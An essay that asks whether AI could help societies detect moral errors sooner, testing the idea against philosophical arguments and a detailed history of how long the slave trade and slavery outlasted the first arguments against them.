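# AI and the faster detection of moral errors, weighed against the costs of slow correction

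## What is the claim that AI could find moral errors sooner?

A moral error is a norm or practice that a society accepts but that is seriously wrong. Slavery is the usual example. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, remarked that three hundred years ago very few people thought it wrong. Philosophers who study moral progress, or improvement in norms and conduct, ask how people came to see such errors and why it took so long. Artificial intelligence has only recently entered that discussion. Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, wrote that a debate about AI's effect on the moral progress of whole societies was missing.

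Much of the later work is speculative. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that AI systems could learn to identify morally relevant features and so help people reflect on their own ethics. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that an AI which outperformed every human at every cognitive task would revise and improve existing moral theories, whereas humans reflect on their moral commitments only occasionally and superficially. The conclusion about AI follows almost entirely from the definition of such a system, so it is not evidence about the systems that exist.

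Traditionalists distrust the whole idea because they think long-standing customs hold lessons that many generations learned by trial and that nobody can fully put into words. They argue that an AI that pressed for moral change could therefore lead a society to abandon norms it still needs before anyone could notice the damage.

The idea goes back to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) describes tradition, in Burke's sense, as a history of error correction stored in institutions and habits, but adds that tradition can also preserve and hide errors. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) argues for a milder version, a "prima facie respect" for established norms that stops short of deference, and allows that the arrival of AI may be a good occasion to rethink the objectionable ones.

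The reply to the traditionalists grants that custom contains knowledge and points to the price of waiting. It has five premises:

1. Societies, present ones included, hold serious moral errors.
2. Slow correction is costly, because the harm continues until the practice stops.
3. Part of that time passes before anyone has detected the error.
4. AI can shorten that part.
5. The harm avoided outweighs the added risk of mistaken reform.

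If all five steps hold, societies have reason to accept AI's help with moral questions even though it will speed up change. The argument depends on every step, and a traditionalist can easily accept the first three.

### Two distinctions the argument needs

A landlord who keeps a tenant's deposit for no reason commits a breach, which is conduct that violates a norm the society already accepts, and that the landlord probably accepts too. If a landlord turned away a gay couple fifty years ago, many of his neighbours would have thought he had behaved properly, and the fault lay in the norm itself. Simon Cushing, who interviewed Anderson, recalled that when he began graduate school, philosophy courses still treated homosexuality itself as a "contemporary moral problem".

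An AI system can find a breach with just the rule and the facts, but to find a moral error it has to question the rule. Skill at finding breaches is weak evidence of skill at finding moral errors. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell count better compliance with valid norms as only one of several kinds of moral progress. A system that caught every stolen deposit would contribute only to that kind.

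Detection and correction are also separate steps. A moral error is detected when someone identifies it and gives reasons that others could check, and corrected when the practice ends in law and in fact. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) gives the example of a philosopher who knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist who knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer who knows how to make a fishing net that spares them. Nobody has detected the error until someone puts these pieces of knowledge together. Even then, dolphins keep drowning until the fishermen change their nets or a legislature makes them.

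The gap between detection and correction affects how much harm earlier detection prevents. Suppose a practice does equal harm every year, someone detects the error in year 60, and the practice ends in year 100. Forty years of harm occur between detection and correction. If AI brings detection forward to year 30 and correction moves forward by the same amount, thirty years of harm never happen. If the practice still ends in year 100, the victims gain nothing, and their society has known about the wrong for seventy years instead of forty. So the five premises need an unstated sixth, that earlier detection brings earlier correction. The political philosopher Agnes Tam gives a reason to doubt this sixth premise in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. On her account, people arguably understood slavery to be wrong long before the British movement against the slave trade began.

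### Williams's case that some grave error is going on now

Williams argues that a serious moral wrong is probably under way in liberal Western society, particularly the United States, though he does not try to identify it. He counts only large-scale wrongs that are closer in severity to death or slavery than to insult, and for which many members of society are responsible.

Williams argues by induction from past societies, nearly all of which had horrific moral blind spots even though many of their members sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Present societies are in a similar position, because they can see how much moral progress they have made but not how much remains to be made. Williams adds that his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, and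 he thinks that people with no moral errors left would probably be the children of people who had very few.

Williams admits that he is no historian and that his view of how sincere past wrongdoers were is largely an impression. A deeper problem is that Rome counts as evidence only because people today condemn what Romans did, yet the conclusion is that people today have unreliable values. This circularity weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because a person can be certain that crucifixion was wrong and still be unsure about prisons. Each correction may also leave fewer errors behind, in which case past frequencies overstate the present risk. That is a reason to lower the estimate, but not nearly enough to bring it close to zero.

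The disjunctive argument doesn't depend on history. Williams lists seven areas in which a society could go badly wrong, and in most of them it could go wrong in opposite directions. If human fetuses have a full right to life, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing a hundred million of them a year is a catastrophe. If the United States imprisoned people at the rate of Britain, Canada or Mexico, at least one and a half million of its prisoners would be free. Someone who is 95% confident in each of 15 independent propositions of the form "this practice is not catastrophic" should be only about 46% confident (0.95 to the power of 15) that all of them are true, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one practice is a catastrophe.

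The obvious objection is that the errors may not be independent. With a 5% chance of error on each of 15 items, the chance of at least one error is 75% if the errors exclude one another and 5% if they always occur together. Williams points to cases that raise the chance. For example, a society can't be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But other items on his list are linked in a way that lowers it. Whether the rich do grave wrong by neglecting the distant poor and whether the living do grave wrong by neglecting future generations both depend on how bad it is to fail to help.

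A made-up case shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a society's moral judgement is broadly sound and each practice carries a 1% risk, and a 10% chance that it is broadly unsound and each carries a 41% risk. The average risk per practice is still 5%, but the chance that all 15 are fine is now about 77%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe drops to 23%. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, including Williams's 95%. He thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be much longer than 15 and some items would be riskier than 5%. Even a 23% chance of a wrong on the scale he describes would be alarming, so the objection weakens the premise but doesn't defeat it.

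Using AI to search for moral errors could produce many false alarms. With the same 15 suspects at 5% each, the expected number of real errors is 0.75, so a system that flagged all of them would wrongly flag about nineteen sound norms for each error it caught. Williams's argument makes it likely that there is an error to find, but people can already produce long lists of suspect practices. The AI would still have to tell which of them are real errors.

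Williams also assumes moral realism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever anyone believes, and he writes for fellow realists. A relativist who thinks morality is whatever a society endorses will say that a whole society cannot be morally mistaken. But the argument does not require realism. Constructivists hold that valid norms are the ones that some idealised process of reasoning would produce, and Buchanan and Powell note that constructivists must also allow for error, since nobody reasons under ideal conditions. Even a relativist has to admit that a society can be wrong about facts. A society that condemns cruelty to conscious creatures, and wrongly believes that dolphins are not conscious, fails by its own standard.

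### How to tell a correction from a mere change

If a society may be wrong about its values, it can't use those values to show that a change in them is an improvement. Some theories of moral progress have this problem because they define progress in advance, as movement toward a set of valid norms or an ideal society. Buchanan and Powell reject such theories because people have so often been wrong about morality, and there is no reason to think the sources of their mistakes have gone away.

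They also borrow a dilemma from the philosopher Gerald Gaus. People can judge an ideal that is close to present arrangements, but it probably shares their blind spots. A distant ideal may avoid those blind spots, but nobody knows enough about life under it to say that it is ideal. Their own account of progress is open to revision as people learn more.

Anderson instead proposes judging the process by which moral beliefs change. In the 2014 interview, she asked whether anything about that process could count as a sign of progress "without just begging the question in favor of our current beliefs". In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that when a change comes from learning or discovery, this gives us reason to think the outcome is an improvement. She names two ways to learn, bias reduction and experiments in living.

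In the Prindle Institute podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson compares reducing bias in moral judgment to blinding a medical trial, which makes a result more reliable but doesn't guarantee that it is true. She worries most about the bias of powerful people judging arrangements that suit them. Her example is Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher, who wanted women to have equal rights at once but proposed keeping most slaves in bondage for decades more, although he granted that slavery violated their rights. An observer can spot that inconsistency without relying on any modern value.

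An experiment in living means trying a new social arrangement and learning from how those affected fare. Defenders of American slavery claimed that slaves were better off than wage workers in the North. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping northward, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, adds that such experiments are more likely to correct systematic bias when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

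She does not think protest is enough. When Cushing observed that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, had adopted the abolitionists' methods, she agreed that social movements are not inherently progressive and suggested asking whether a movement speaks truth to power.

The process test also has problems. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) distinguishes procedures that are likely to yield progress from procedures whose results count as progress because the procedure produced them. Anderson's claim that a good process gives us "reason to believe" is most naturally read as being about the first kind. The paper mainly discusses a theory of the second kind, by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, but two of the difficulties it raises also bear on Anderson's claim.

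One problem is that philosophers learn what a good process looks like by studying cases such as abolition, which they have already judged to be progress, so their standard reflects some present values. The other problem is false consciousness. When a subordinate group has come to accept its place, nobody complains, and a process that relies on complaints has nothing to respond to. The paper concludes that people almost always learn that something is morally wrong by being told. An AI that could notice a harm before its victims protested would therefore add something the process lacks.

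Tam challenges the central example, arguing that the enslaved did not take part equally or directly in the British campaign against the slave trade and that much of its appeal was to national honour. One of the least disputed improvements in history therefore does poorly by Anderson's standard of participation. The sensible response is to treat the test as evidence that comes in degrees. A change deserves more trust when the people it affects helped to make it and could report on the results, and a low score is a reason to examine the change more closely. People can use this test, unlike a fixed list of correct norms, while the answer is still in dispute, as it would be for any reform that an AI proposed.

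### What AI is supposed to add

Proposals about AI differ over whether people or AI would detect moral errors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) imagines ancient Greeks building powerful AI with Greek values, and recommends that developers change the goals of AI systems as people identify moral mistakes. The reply to the traditionalists requires that, at least sometimes, AI finds the errors and people learn from it. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* itself concedes that this is difficult, because systems that learn from human moral decisions risk perpetuating the biases in them.

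Buchanan and Powell hold that judgements about moral progress are more reliable when people have good factual information, including information about the consequences of living by a norm, and when deliberation does not shut out alternative points of view. The jobs that the reply assigns to AI match those conditions closely. AI is supposed to gather evidence of harm, model the consequences of keeping or changing a norm, and give dissenters a hearing. Each job needs its own test, because success in one is little evidence of success in the others. A system that finds a pattern of injuries in a million hospital records may be unable to predict how a change in the law will affect family life thirty years later, and it may be no better than a newspaper editor at recognising when an apparent crank is right.

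## How long did slavery outlast the first arguments against it, and what did the delay cost?

Critics had good arguments against the African slave trade by the 1540s. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888, more than three centuries later. This delay casts doubt on the premise that finding a moral error sooner means ending it sooner, and it makes slavery an obvious case for measuring the harm that slow correction does.

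The general case against slavery is older still. In the Jesuit magazine *America* (2023), the historian Christopher Kellerman traces it back to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop. In *All Oppression Shall Cease*, he accepts that such thinking was rare before the Quakers took up the cause in the late seventeenth century. But he finds the later abolitionists' main theological arguments in writers from hundreds of years earlier, and he rejects the idea that nobody knew slavery was wrong.

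Objections to slavery became specific in the sixteenth century. In 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told Spanish colonists on Hispaniola that they were living in mortal sin because they had enslaved the island's people. Another Dominican, Bartolomé de las Casas, defended the same people and at one point suggested bringing in African slaves to spare them. He later regretted this, writing that he had not known how unjustly the Portuguese captured Africans and that once he found out he would not have made the proposal "for all the world" (Gaetano, 2020). In *A Comparison of the Voices of the Spanish Bartolomé de Las Casas*, Orique compares him with Fernando Oliveira, a Portuguese priest of the same century who condemned the wars that fed the slave trade on the West African coast.

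Most of the abolition dates below come from SlaveVoyages' *Glossary*, part of a database that historians have built from the records of slaving voyages.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1511 | Montesinos condemns the enslavement of the people of Hispaniola |
| 1540s | Las Casas turns against the African slave trade |
| 1686 | The Holy Office in Rome condemns the capture and sale of innocent Africans |
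| 1688 | Four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petition against slavery |
| 1776 | Philadelphia Quakers forbid their members to own slaves |
| 1794 | France ends its slave trade, but later restores it |
| 1802 | Denmark ends its slave trade |
| 1807 | Britain ends its slave trade |
| 1808 | The United States bans the import of slaves |
| 1833 | Britain passes a law to end slavery in its empire |
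| 1865 | Slavery ends in the United States |
| 1867 | Spain ends the slave trade to Cuba |
| 1869 | Portugal abolishes slavery in its colonies |
| 1886 | Slavery ends in Cuba |
| 1888 | Slavery ends in Brazil |

Several of these governments passed laws that didn't stop the practice, and Brazil did so more than once. It agreed with Britain to end its slave trade by March 1830, but merchants sent as many ships as they could before the deadline, so the trade to Brazil peaked in 1828 and 1829. Brazil passed an enforcement law in 1831, but it achieved little, and the trade continued for roughly two more decades, until about 1852.

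### Mendonça's case in Rome

Lourenço da Silva de Mendonça belonged to the royal family of Ndongo, a kingdom in what is now Angola. The Portuguese destroyed its capital in 1671 and shipped the royals to Brazil, where he saw how planters treated enslaved Angolans. Officials feared the exiles would join forces with Palmares, a large community of people who had escaped from slavery, and in 1673 they sent him to Portugal. There he studied law and theology and became attorney for a brotherhood of Black Catholics in Lisbon.

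Nafafé (2022), in the *Introduction* to his book on Mendonça, reconstructs this life from archives in several countries. He infers some of it, because the Portuguese records of the exiles give only first names. Earlier scholars thought the man who came to Rome was a Brazilian of mixed descent who claimed royal blood.

On 6 March 1684 Mendonça put his case to the Congregation for the Propagation of the Faith, the Vatican department in charge of missions. He described owners who burned slaves with sealing wax and resin, and people who killed themselves because they knew their children would be slaves too. He asked the pope to excommunicate anyone who took part in buying or selling Christian slaves. The cardinals were shaken, and wrote to the papal ambassadors in Madrid and Lisbon about "such a detestable abuse as to sell human blood", telling them to press both crowns for severe penalties.

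Historians disagree about whether Mendonça sought to end all slavery. Richard Gray, who first brought the case to public attention, thought Mendonça sought freedom for enslaved African Christians and their children, and did not ask for a universal condemnation of slavery. Nafafé reads the case as a demand for complete abolition, made on behalf of Africans, Indigenous Americans and Jewish converts. Hawthorne, in *African Intellectuals and Abolitionists*, admires Nafafé's book but wishes it had quoted more of Mendonça's own words. The petitions that Gaetano summarises focus on baptised slaves, which fits Gray's reading better, but a lawyer addressing cardinals had good reason to emphasise Christians whatever he believed about everyone else.

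The case may have had one quick effect. Nafafé (2022), in *Mendonça's Quest for Abolition and the Tussle between the Portuguese Overseas Council*, treats a Portuguese law of 18 March 1684 as a direct response to it. Toby Green, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, finds the argument convincing and explains that the law limited the length of slave voyages and made it harder for merchants to misreport how many people were on board. But twelve days is very little time for news to travel from Rome to Lisbon and for a government to draft shipping rules. The crown may have expected the case, since Mendonça had been making it in Madrid for some time, though the connection is still a conjecture.

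Two Capuchin friars, José de Jaca and Epifanio de Moirans, strengthened the case when they reached Rome in 1685. They had preached on the sugar plantations of Cuba, and Jaca had refused absolution to colonists who would not free their slaves. A vicar excommunicated them in 1681 and the authorities shipped them back to Spain. Moirans's position, which covered most of what an abolitionist would argue in 1830, was that nobody could lawfully buy or sell African slaves, that owners had to free them on pain of damnation, and that owners also owed them compensation for their work.

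The Congregation had no authority to decide questions of doctrine, so the friars' propositions went to the Holy Office (the Roman Inquisition). Nothing happened for more than a year. Mendonça petitioned again on 14 January 1686, and on 20 March the Holy Office declared that it agreed with every proposition.

The part of the ruling printed in Christianity Today forbids capturing by force or deceit "Blacks and other natives who have harmed no one", and buying or selling people captured in that way. Those who hold them must free them, and captors, buyers and owners must all pay compensation. The article calls this an unambiguous condemnation of slavery and blames kings and colonists for not listening. History Today's *The Kongo Kingdom and the Papacy* describes the same ruling as a condemnation of the "gravest abuses" of the trade.

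Every answer concerns people who had done no harm and whom someone had taken by force or deceit, so the wording fits neither description exactly. Theologians of the time still accepted that captives taken in a just war could lawfully be enslaved, and the friars had left that exception in place. How much of the trade the ruling condemned therefore depended on how many captives came from just wars. The friars argued that the wars in Africa were plainly unjust and that traders never cared how anyone had become a captive. If they were right about the facts, the Holy Office had condemned nearly the whole trade. But a merchant who preferred to assume that his captives were prisoners of a just war could read the same text as a rule against kidnapping. The Holy Office did not later act as if it had condemned slavery. As Kellerman points out in the magazine America, about two decades before 1888 it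 declared that slavery was "not at all contrary to natural and divine law".

Rome sent the ruling to bishops in Angola and Spain and to its ambassadors, but without the threat of excommunication that Mendonça had asked for. The bishops were politically loyal to kings who resisted any interference in church affairs. In Spain, the Council of the Indies had already defended slavery in an opinion that cited the trouble over the two friars as a warning that abolition would bring unrest. The states ignored the ruling. History Today's *The Vatican and the Atlantic Slave Trade* (1981) argues that rigorous enforcement would have halted almost all the trade's worst excesses a century before the British campaign.

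Gregory XVI became the first pope to condemn the trade in public in 1839, at Britain's request, but American bishops soon explained that he had not condemned owning slaves. Leo XIII went further in 1888. That February, the Brazilian abolitionist Joaquim Nabuco had asked him for a letter that might encourage Brazil's princess regent to end slavery. Brazil's prime minister got the letter delayed, and the Vatican released it on 24 May, eleven days after she had signed abolition into law and 204 years after Mendonça's appeal.

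### The Germantown petition

On 18 April 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, now part of Philadelphia, signed a petition against slavery. One was Francis Daniel Pastorius, a young German lawyer. Mueller, in *Early Protests*, calls it the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas, but the friars had been preaching against slavery in Cuba some years before. The petition does seem to have been the first such protest in the English colonies.

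The National Park Service's *Germantown Friends’ First Protest Against Slavery, 1688* includes a transcript of the petition, which is short and well argued. The four men started from the Golden Rule and asked whether any of their readers would agree to be sold for life. They wrote that people on ships feared being captured and enslaved by Turks, and that Christians who did the same were worse. Quakers held that stealing was unlawful, so they should also refuse to buy what others had stolen. Quakers condemned adultery, yet owners broke up marriages by selling wives away from their husbands. The petitioners also asked what would happen if the slaves rose up, and whether they did not have as much right to fight for their freedom as their masters had to keep them enslaved.

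The men ended by asking anyone who thought Christians were free to treat people this way to explain why. Few examples of detecting a moral error are plainer, since they set out their reasons and asked to be corrected.

Three Quaker meetings considered the 1688 Germantown petition against slavery, and none ruled on it. The local monthly meeting took it up on 30 April and found it too "weighty" to meddle with. In June, the quarterly meeting in Philadelphia agreed and sent it on. The Yearly Meeting at Burlington declined to give a judgement because the matter had "so general a relation to many other parts". According to the National Park Service's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, the Yearly Meeting's minutes mention a plan to send the petition to London, but there is no direct evidence that anyone sent it, and the London minutes never mention it directly.

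The 1688 Quaker petition against slavery then disappeared. In 1696 another Quaker, Cadwalader Morgan, brought his own protest, and the Yearly Meeting advised members not to encourage the import of more slaves but did not forbid it. Philadelphia Quakers forbade slaveholding in 1776, 88 years after the petition. Those who won the argument apparently did so without the petition and had to make the case anew. The petition was found in 1844, when the growing abolitionist movement drew attention to it, then lost again until 2005, when it was found in a vault at a Philadelphia meeting house.

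Three levels of a religious body read the argument and did not act on it. None of them said that it was wrong, and the monthly meeting even noted that it was closely related to the truth. The document was lost only after they had decided, so its loss does not explain their inaction.

### What the delay cost

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade* estimates that traders forced 12,521,337 people onto ships between 1501 and 1866. It divides the total into 25-year periods, which show roughly how many people were forced aboard after each stage of the argument against slavery.

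| Counting from | What had happened by then | People embarked from then on | Share of the whole trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1551 | Las Casas had turned against the trade | 12,457,212 | 99% |
| 1701 | The Holy Office had ruled and the Germantown Quakers had petitioned | 10,368,198 | 83% |
| 1776 | Philadelphia Quakers forbade slaveholding in that year | 5,882,249 | 47% |
| 1801 | Denmark and Britain were about to end their own trades | 3,873,579 | 31% |

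Counting from 1701 leaves out perhaps 400,000 people whom traders shipped between 1686 and 1700. The totals are also imprecise because, as Green notes, captains often registered only a third or a half of the people on board to evade taxes, and historians have to estimate the rest. The proportions are more trustworthy. More than four fifths of the people who crossed the Atlantic in slave ships did so after critics had put a complete argument against slavery before the Vatican, and nearly half after a whole religious community in Philadelphia had accepted it.

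At the height of the trade, between 1776 and 1800, traders shipped about 80,000 people a year, or 220 a day, which is a concrete measure of the harm done by a year's delay. Almost two million of the 12.5 million people shipped over the whole trade died at sea, according to America. If the death rate had been constant, about 900,000 of those deaths would have come after 1775, but the real number is probably lower because the crossing became less deadly. These figures exclude people who died in slave raids or on the march to the coast.

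Slavery could grow without the Atlantic slave trade. The American Social History Project's *Background Information on Slavery in the U.S* puts the enslaved population of the United States at 697,621 in 1790 and 3,953,760 in 1860, a more than fivefold increase, even though Congress banned the import of enslaved people in 1808. Only about 450,000 of the 11 million Africans whom traders landed in the Western Hemisphere came to the United States, so nearly all of the growth came from births. In the same seventy years, owners and dealers moved about a million enslaved people from the coast to states such as Alabama, Mississippi and Texas.

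Hacker (2020), in *From ‘20. and odd’ to 10 million*, estimates that about 10 million people were ever slaves in the United States, counting from 1619, and that they worked 410 billion hours. That averages 41,000 hours each, about twenty years of full-time work today, and the average includes children who died before they could work. Hours are arguably a better measure than money. *Stolen Lives* argues that owners took slaves' time, effort and creativity, and that the wealth slaves produced does not capture this loss.

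Some costs of slavery outlasted abolition. The political scientists Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen compared the share of each Southern county's population that was enslaved in 1860 with white residents' answers to surveys about 150 years later. Whites in the counties with the highest shares were more likely to oppose affirmative action and to express racial resentment. Because counties differ in many ways, the researchers also used the land's suitability for cotton, which predicts where planters brought slaves and could not have been caused by anyone's opinions. This method works only if the land's suitability for cotton affected present attitudes only through slavery. Cotton farming continued for generations after 1865, often under harsh sharecropping contracts, so some of the effect may come from that later period. Acharya and his colleagues attribute much of the effect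 to the years after abolition, when white Southerners had political and economic reasons to keep freed people down, and they think that families and communities then passed the attitudes on. Earlier abolition would not necessarily have prevented this.

### How much of this could earlier detection have saved?

Critics had already recognized that slavery was wrong by 1700, and 10.4 million people boarded slave ships after that. Abolition in 1700 could have spared at most that many people the crossing. Earlier detection would have spared far fewer, and perhaps none.

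The delay was partly because nobody in the 1680s who accepted the argument had the power to act on it. Kellerman writes in America magazine that any pope since the 1540s could have issued nearly the same condemnation as Gregory XVI did in 1839. That is true, but issuing a condemnation did not mean it would be enforced. Christianity Today notes that it was illegal to publish papal decrees in Spain's colonies without the king's consent. When Jesuits in Rio de Janeiro read out a papal bull of 1639 against enslaving Indigenous people, rioters attacked their college. Popes also had no authority over Protestants. Ships under the flags of Portugal, Spain and France carried about 52% of the people embarked in the eighteenth century, so even if every Catholic captain had obeyed, that would not have stopped the ships that carried nearly half of the trade. Spanish colonies bought many of their slaves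 from foreign carriers, so an obedient Spain would have cut demand as well as shipping, but there is no sign that Spain would have obeyed.

The Philadelphia Quakers had authority over one small group. If they had banned slaveholding in 1688, they would have freed the slaves of Quakers 88 years sooner, but the ban would not have applied to the Anglican planters of Virginia or Jamaica.

A country that abolished its slave trade could also lose the business to its rivals, and the shipping estimates suggest this happened on a large scale. British ships carried 748,612 people in 1776–1800, 283,959 in 1801–1825, and none after that. Over the same two periods, the number carried on Portuguese and Brazilian ships rose from 673,167 to 1,160,601, and on Spanish ships from 6,415 to 168,087. Across all flags, the increases offset 84% of the decreases, and the total trade shrank by only 7%.

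That does not mean that 84% of the British trade moved elsewhere. After 1810, slavers often sailed under false flags, so some of the apparent newcomers were established slavers. Brazil and Cuba might also have bought more slaves whatever Britain did, in which case British abolition saved more people than the totals suggest. But there are signs from elsewhere that the trade moved when it was restricted. When a treaty barred the Portuguese from trading north of the equator except at Ouidah, that port became the region's main slaving outlet.

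British ships carried about a million enslaved people across the Atlantic between 1776 and 1807. If Britain had ended its trade in 1776 and none of it had moved to other countries' ships, all of them would have escaped the crossing. If 84% of the trade had moved, about 165,000 would have escaped it. If detecting the error sooner had also had only a one in four chance of leading Parliament to act sooner, the expected number would drop to about 41,000. The 84% is a crude stand-in for a rate that nobody can observe, and the one in four is made up, but the example shows how much such assumptions can reduce an upper estimate in the millions.

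American slavery is less exposed to this problem. Freeing the 697,621 people enslaved in 1790 would have spared them and their descendants, and no foreign captain could have stepped in to continue slavery in Virginia. But enslaved people elsewhere might still have grown the cotton. *The age of intra-African migration* reports that slave imports into Egypt rose markedly as its cotton farming expanded, especially while the American Civil War disrupted supplies. It also reports that enslavement within Africa spread as the ocean slave trades declined, and that by the third quarter of the nineteenth century perhaps one African in five was a slave. That estimate is very rough, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who escaped the ships went free.

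The most serious doubt is whether an earlier start would have led anywhere. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that organised abolition in Britain depended on particular circumstances and did not follow automatically from moral progress. By the mid-eighteenth century, many Britons disliked slavery but did nothing about it. On Brown's account, the American Revolution changed this. Both sides accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery, and losing the colonies made people in Britain anxious about the empire's moral standing, so opposing the slave trade became a way to show virtue. Brown thinks that without that crisis, a campaign might have come later or not at all.

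Several places turned against slavery at about the same time, but this would be strong evidence that abolition was coming anyway only if each had acted independently. Northern American states began to free slaves in the 1770s, France ended its slave trade in 1794, and Denmark and Britain followed within fifteen years. The same revolutions and wars affected all of them, and reformers in one country read what reformers in another had written, so these four or five cases may be closer to one. France also reversed its decision, which is hard to reconcile with the view that abolition was bound to happen.

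Good arguments against slavery reached Rome and Philadelphia in the 1680s, about a hundred years before a movement began. That delay fits Brown's account better than the view that good arguments are enough to start a movement. An even earlier petition would probably have failed too.

The millions in the table are people whom abolition failed to save. They are an upper limit on what an earlier end to the trade could have achieved, but they do not include anyone whom the actual abolition spared. Without the British campaign, which may not have been inevitable, the trade might have continued long after 1867, and at the pace of the late eighteenth century each extra decade would have carried off another 800,000 people. Anything that made such a movement more likely to form could therefore have been worth more than the table suggests, even if it did not bring the first argument forward.

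## Did past moral errors persist for lack of information or because of interest and power?

Slavery persisted for centuries partly because people did not know better and partly because it was profitable. Gathering evidence and testing arguments could have freed slaves sooner where ignorance was the cause, but would have changed little where profit was. The balance between these causes affects how much good earlier detection of moral errors can do.

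The information explanation is that moral errors lasted because people lacked facts or arguments. A person might not know what happens on a slave ship, or might know and not see that it is wrong. The interest explanation is that errors lasted because powerful people gained from them. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Who should object first | How defenders should react to criticism | When the practice should end |
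|---|---|---|---|
| People lacked the facts | Those who see the practice up close | They change their minds when they learn what happens | Soon after the facts spread |
| People lacked moral insight | Those who think hard about it or hear a good argument | They have no answer, and many give way | Soon after the argument spreads |
| Powerful people gained from it | Those who gain nothing from it | They find new justifications | When it stops paying, or when its beneficiaries lose power |

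Slavery is the past moral error that a lack of information explains least well. Ship captains and planters knew more about it than anyone except the slaves, and few of them objected. But they also made money from it, so self-interest could equally explain their silence. A more useful case is John Newton, the slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". He left the sea in 1754 and condemned the trade in print in 1788. For most of those 34 years he knew exactly what happened on the ships and no longer earned his living from them. Yet according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, this deeply religious man had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. He is only one man, but neither a lack of information nor profit explains his delay very well.

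### Ignorance that people choose

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams thinks the main obstacle to moral progress is "affected ignorance", which means choosing not to know what one can and should know. Her examples include a torturer who calls one method of torture "the parrot's swing", a banker who insists on not hearing how the bank makes its profits, and a mother who never asks how her son can afford expensive gifts. All of them lack information, but they lack it because knowing would be inconvenient, which is closer to the interest explanation. The inconvenience need not be financial, since the mother may care nothing for the gifts and simply not want to learn that her son deals drugs.

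Moody-Adams also makes the stronger claim that no culture can leave a person unable to see that its practices are wrong. She argues that anyone who can form a sentence can form its negation, so any slaveholder could have imagined a world without slaves. Critics reply that an ancient Greek could say the words "a world without slavery is possible" without having any reason to take them seriously. Aristotle's aristocratic life may also have kept him from seeing good evidence of what enslaved people were capable of. *Knowing Better* defends the middle position that people often stay ignorant, without choosing to, in ways that benefit them.

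The critics are probably right that not everyone chose to be ignorant. For anyone trying to end a wrong, though, it matters more that both kinds of ignorance can survive the publication of evidence. People who would rather not know do not read it. Evidence helps more when it is hard to avoid, and the British abolitionists seem to have understood this. They circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people lying in the hold. Thomas Clarkson, who led much of the campaign, wrote that it seemed to make "an instantaneous impression of horror" on everyone who saw it. Clarkson was not a neutral judge, but the historian Christopher Leslie Brown gives a similar account of the strategy. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he describes it as "making visible what everybody knew but didn't want to think about".

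### Anderson on power and moral bias

Elizabeth Anderson blames power more than ignorance. She thinks people who can enforce their demands on others without answering to anyone find it extraordinarily hard to tell what is right from what they want, and that they bend the facts or the principle, often without noticing. Tam recounts one of her examples. After emancipation, former slaves refused to work long hours on plantations, and production fell. Many whites, including abolitionists, took this as a sign that black people were unfit for freedom. The freed people were growing food for themselves, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They were trying to be their own bosses, which white Americans admired in a man.

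Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, argues that the usual tools of moral philosophy did little against such bias. The four Quakers at Germantown opened their petition with the Golden Rule, but a slaveholder could accept the rule and answer that if he were as helpless as he believed Africans to be, he would want a master to look after him. The equality of all people before God did not settle the dispute either, because both sides accepted it and disagreed about what it required on earth. Reflective equilibrium, which adjusts general principles and particular judgements until they fit together, did not clearly favour the abolitionists. Many white abolitionists shared the slaveholders' premises about race, authority and the Bible, which can be made consistent with slavery.

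In her view, contention by the wronged did more. By contention she means open, collective resistance to a norm, such as escape, boycotts, mass protest and rebellion. She writes that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires. Resistance also conveys information. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves ran away, broke tools and fought back, and the authorities responded by granting rights such as free Saturday afternoons and a formal way to complain about abuse. Later, former slaves who fought as soldiers made it harder to claim that black people were unfit for freedom.

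The evidence for contention is ambiguous. An authority that grants slaves free Saturday afternoons to stop them from breaking tools may have learned only that cruelty is expensive, and the interest explanation predicts that bargain too. Anderson needs cases in which resistance changed what people believed. The example of the soldiers is therefore more relevant, though the evidence on it from the American South is not encouraging.

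A critic can also object that if moral progress requires resistance by the wronged, then animals, infants and future generations can never benefit from it, yet many countries have passed laws to protect animals and children. Anderson can partly answer the further objection that she draws a general law from the history of one country. Her case studies include Britain as well as the United States, and she examines the struggles of freed people in Haiti and Jamaica over the terms of free labour. She also discusses the American civil rights movement and the campaign for gay rights. But most of these cases concern Atlantic slavery or its aftermath, so they support a general law less strongly than the same number of unrelated cases would.

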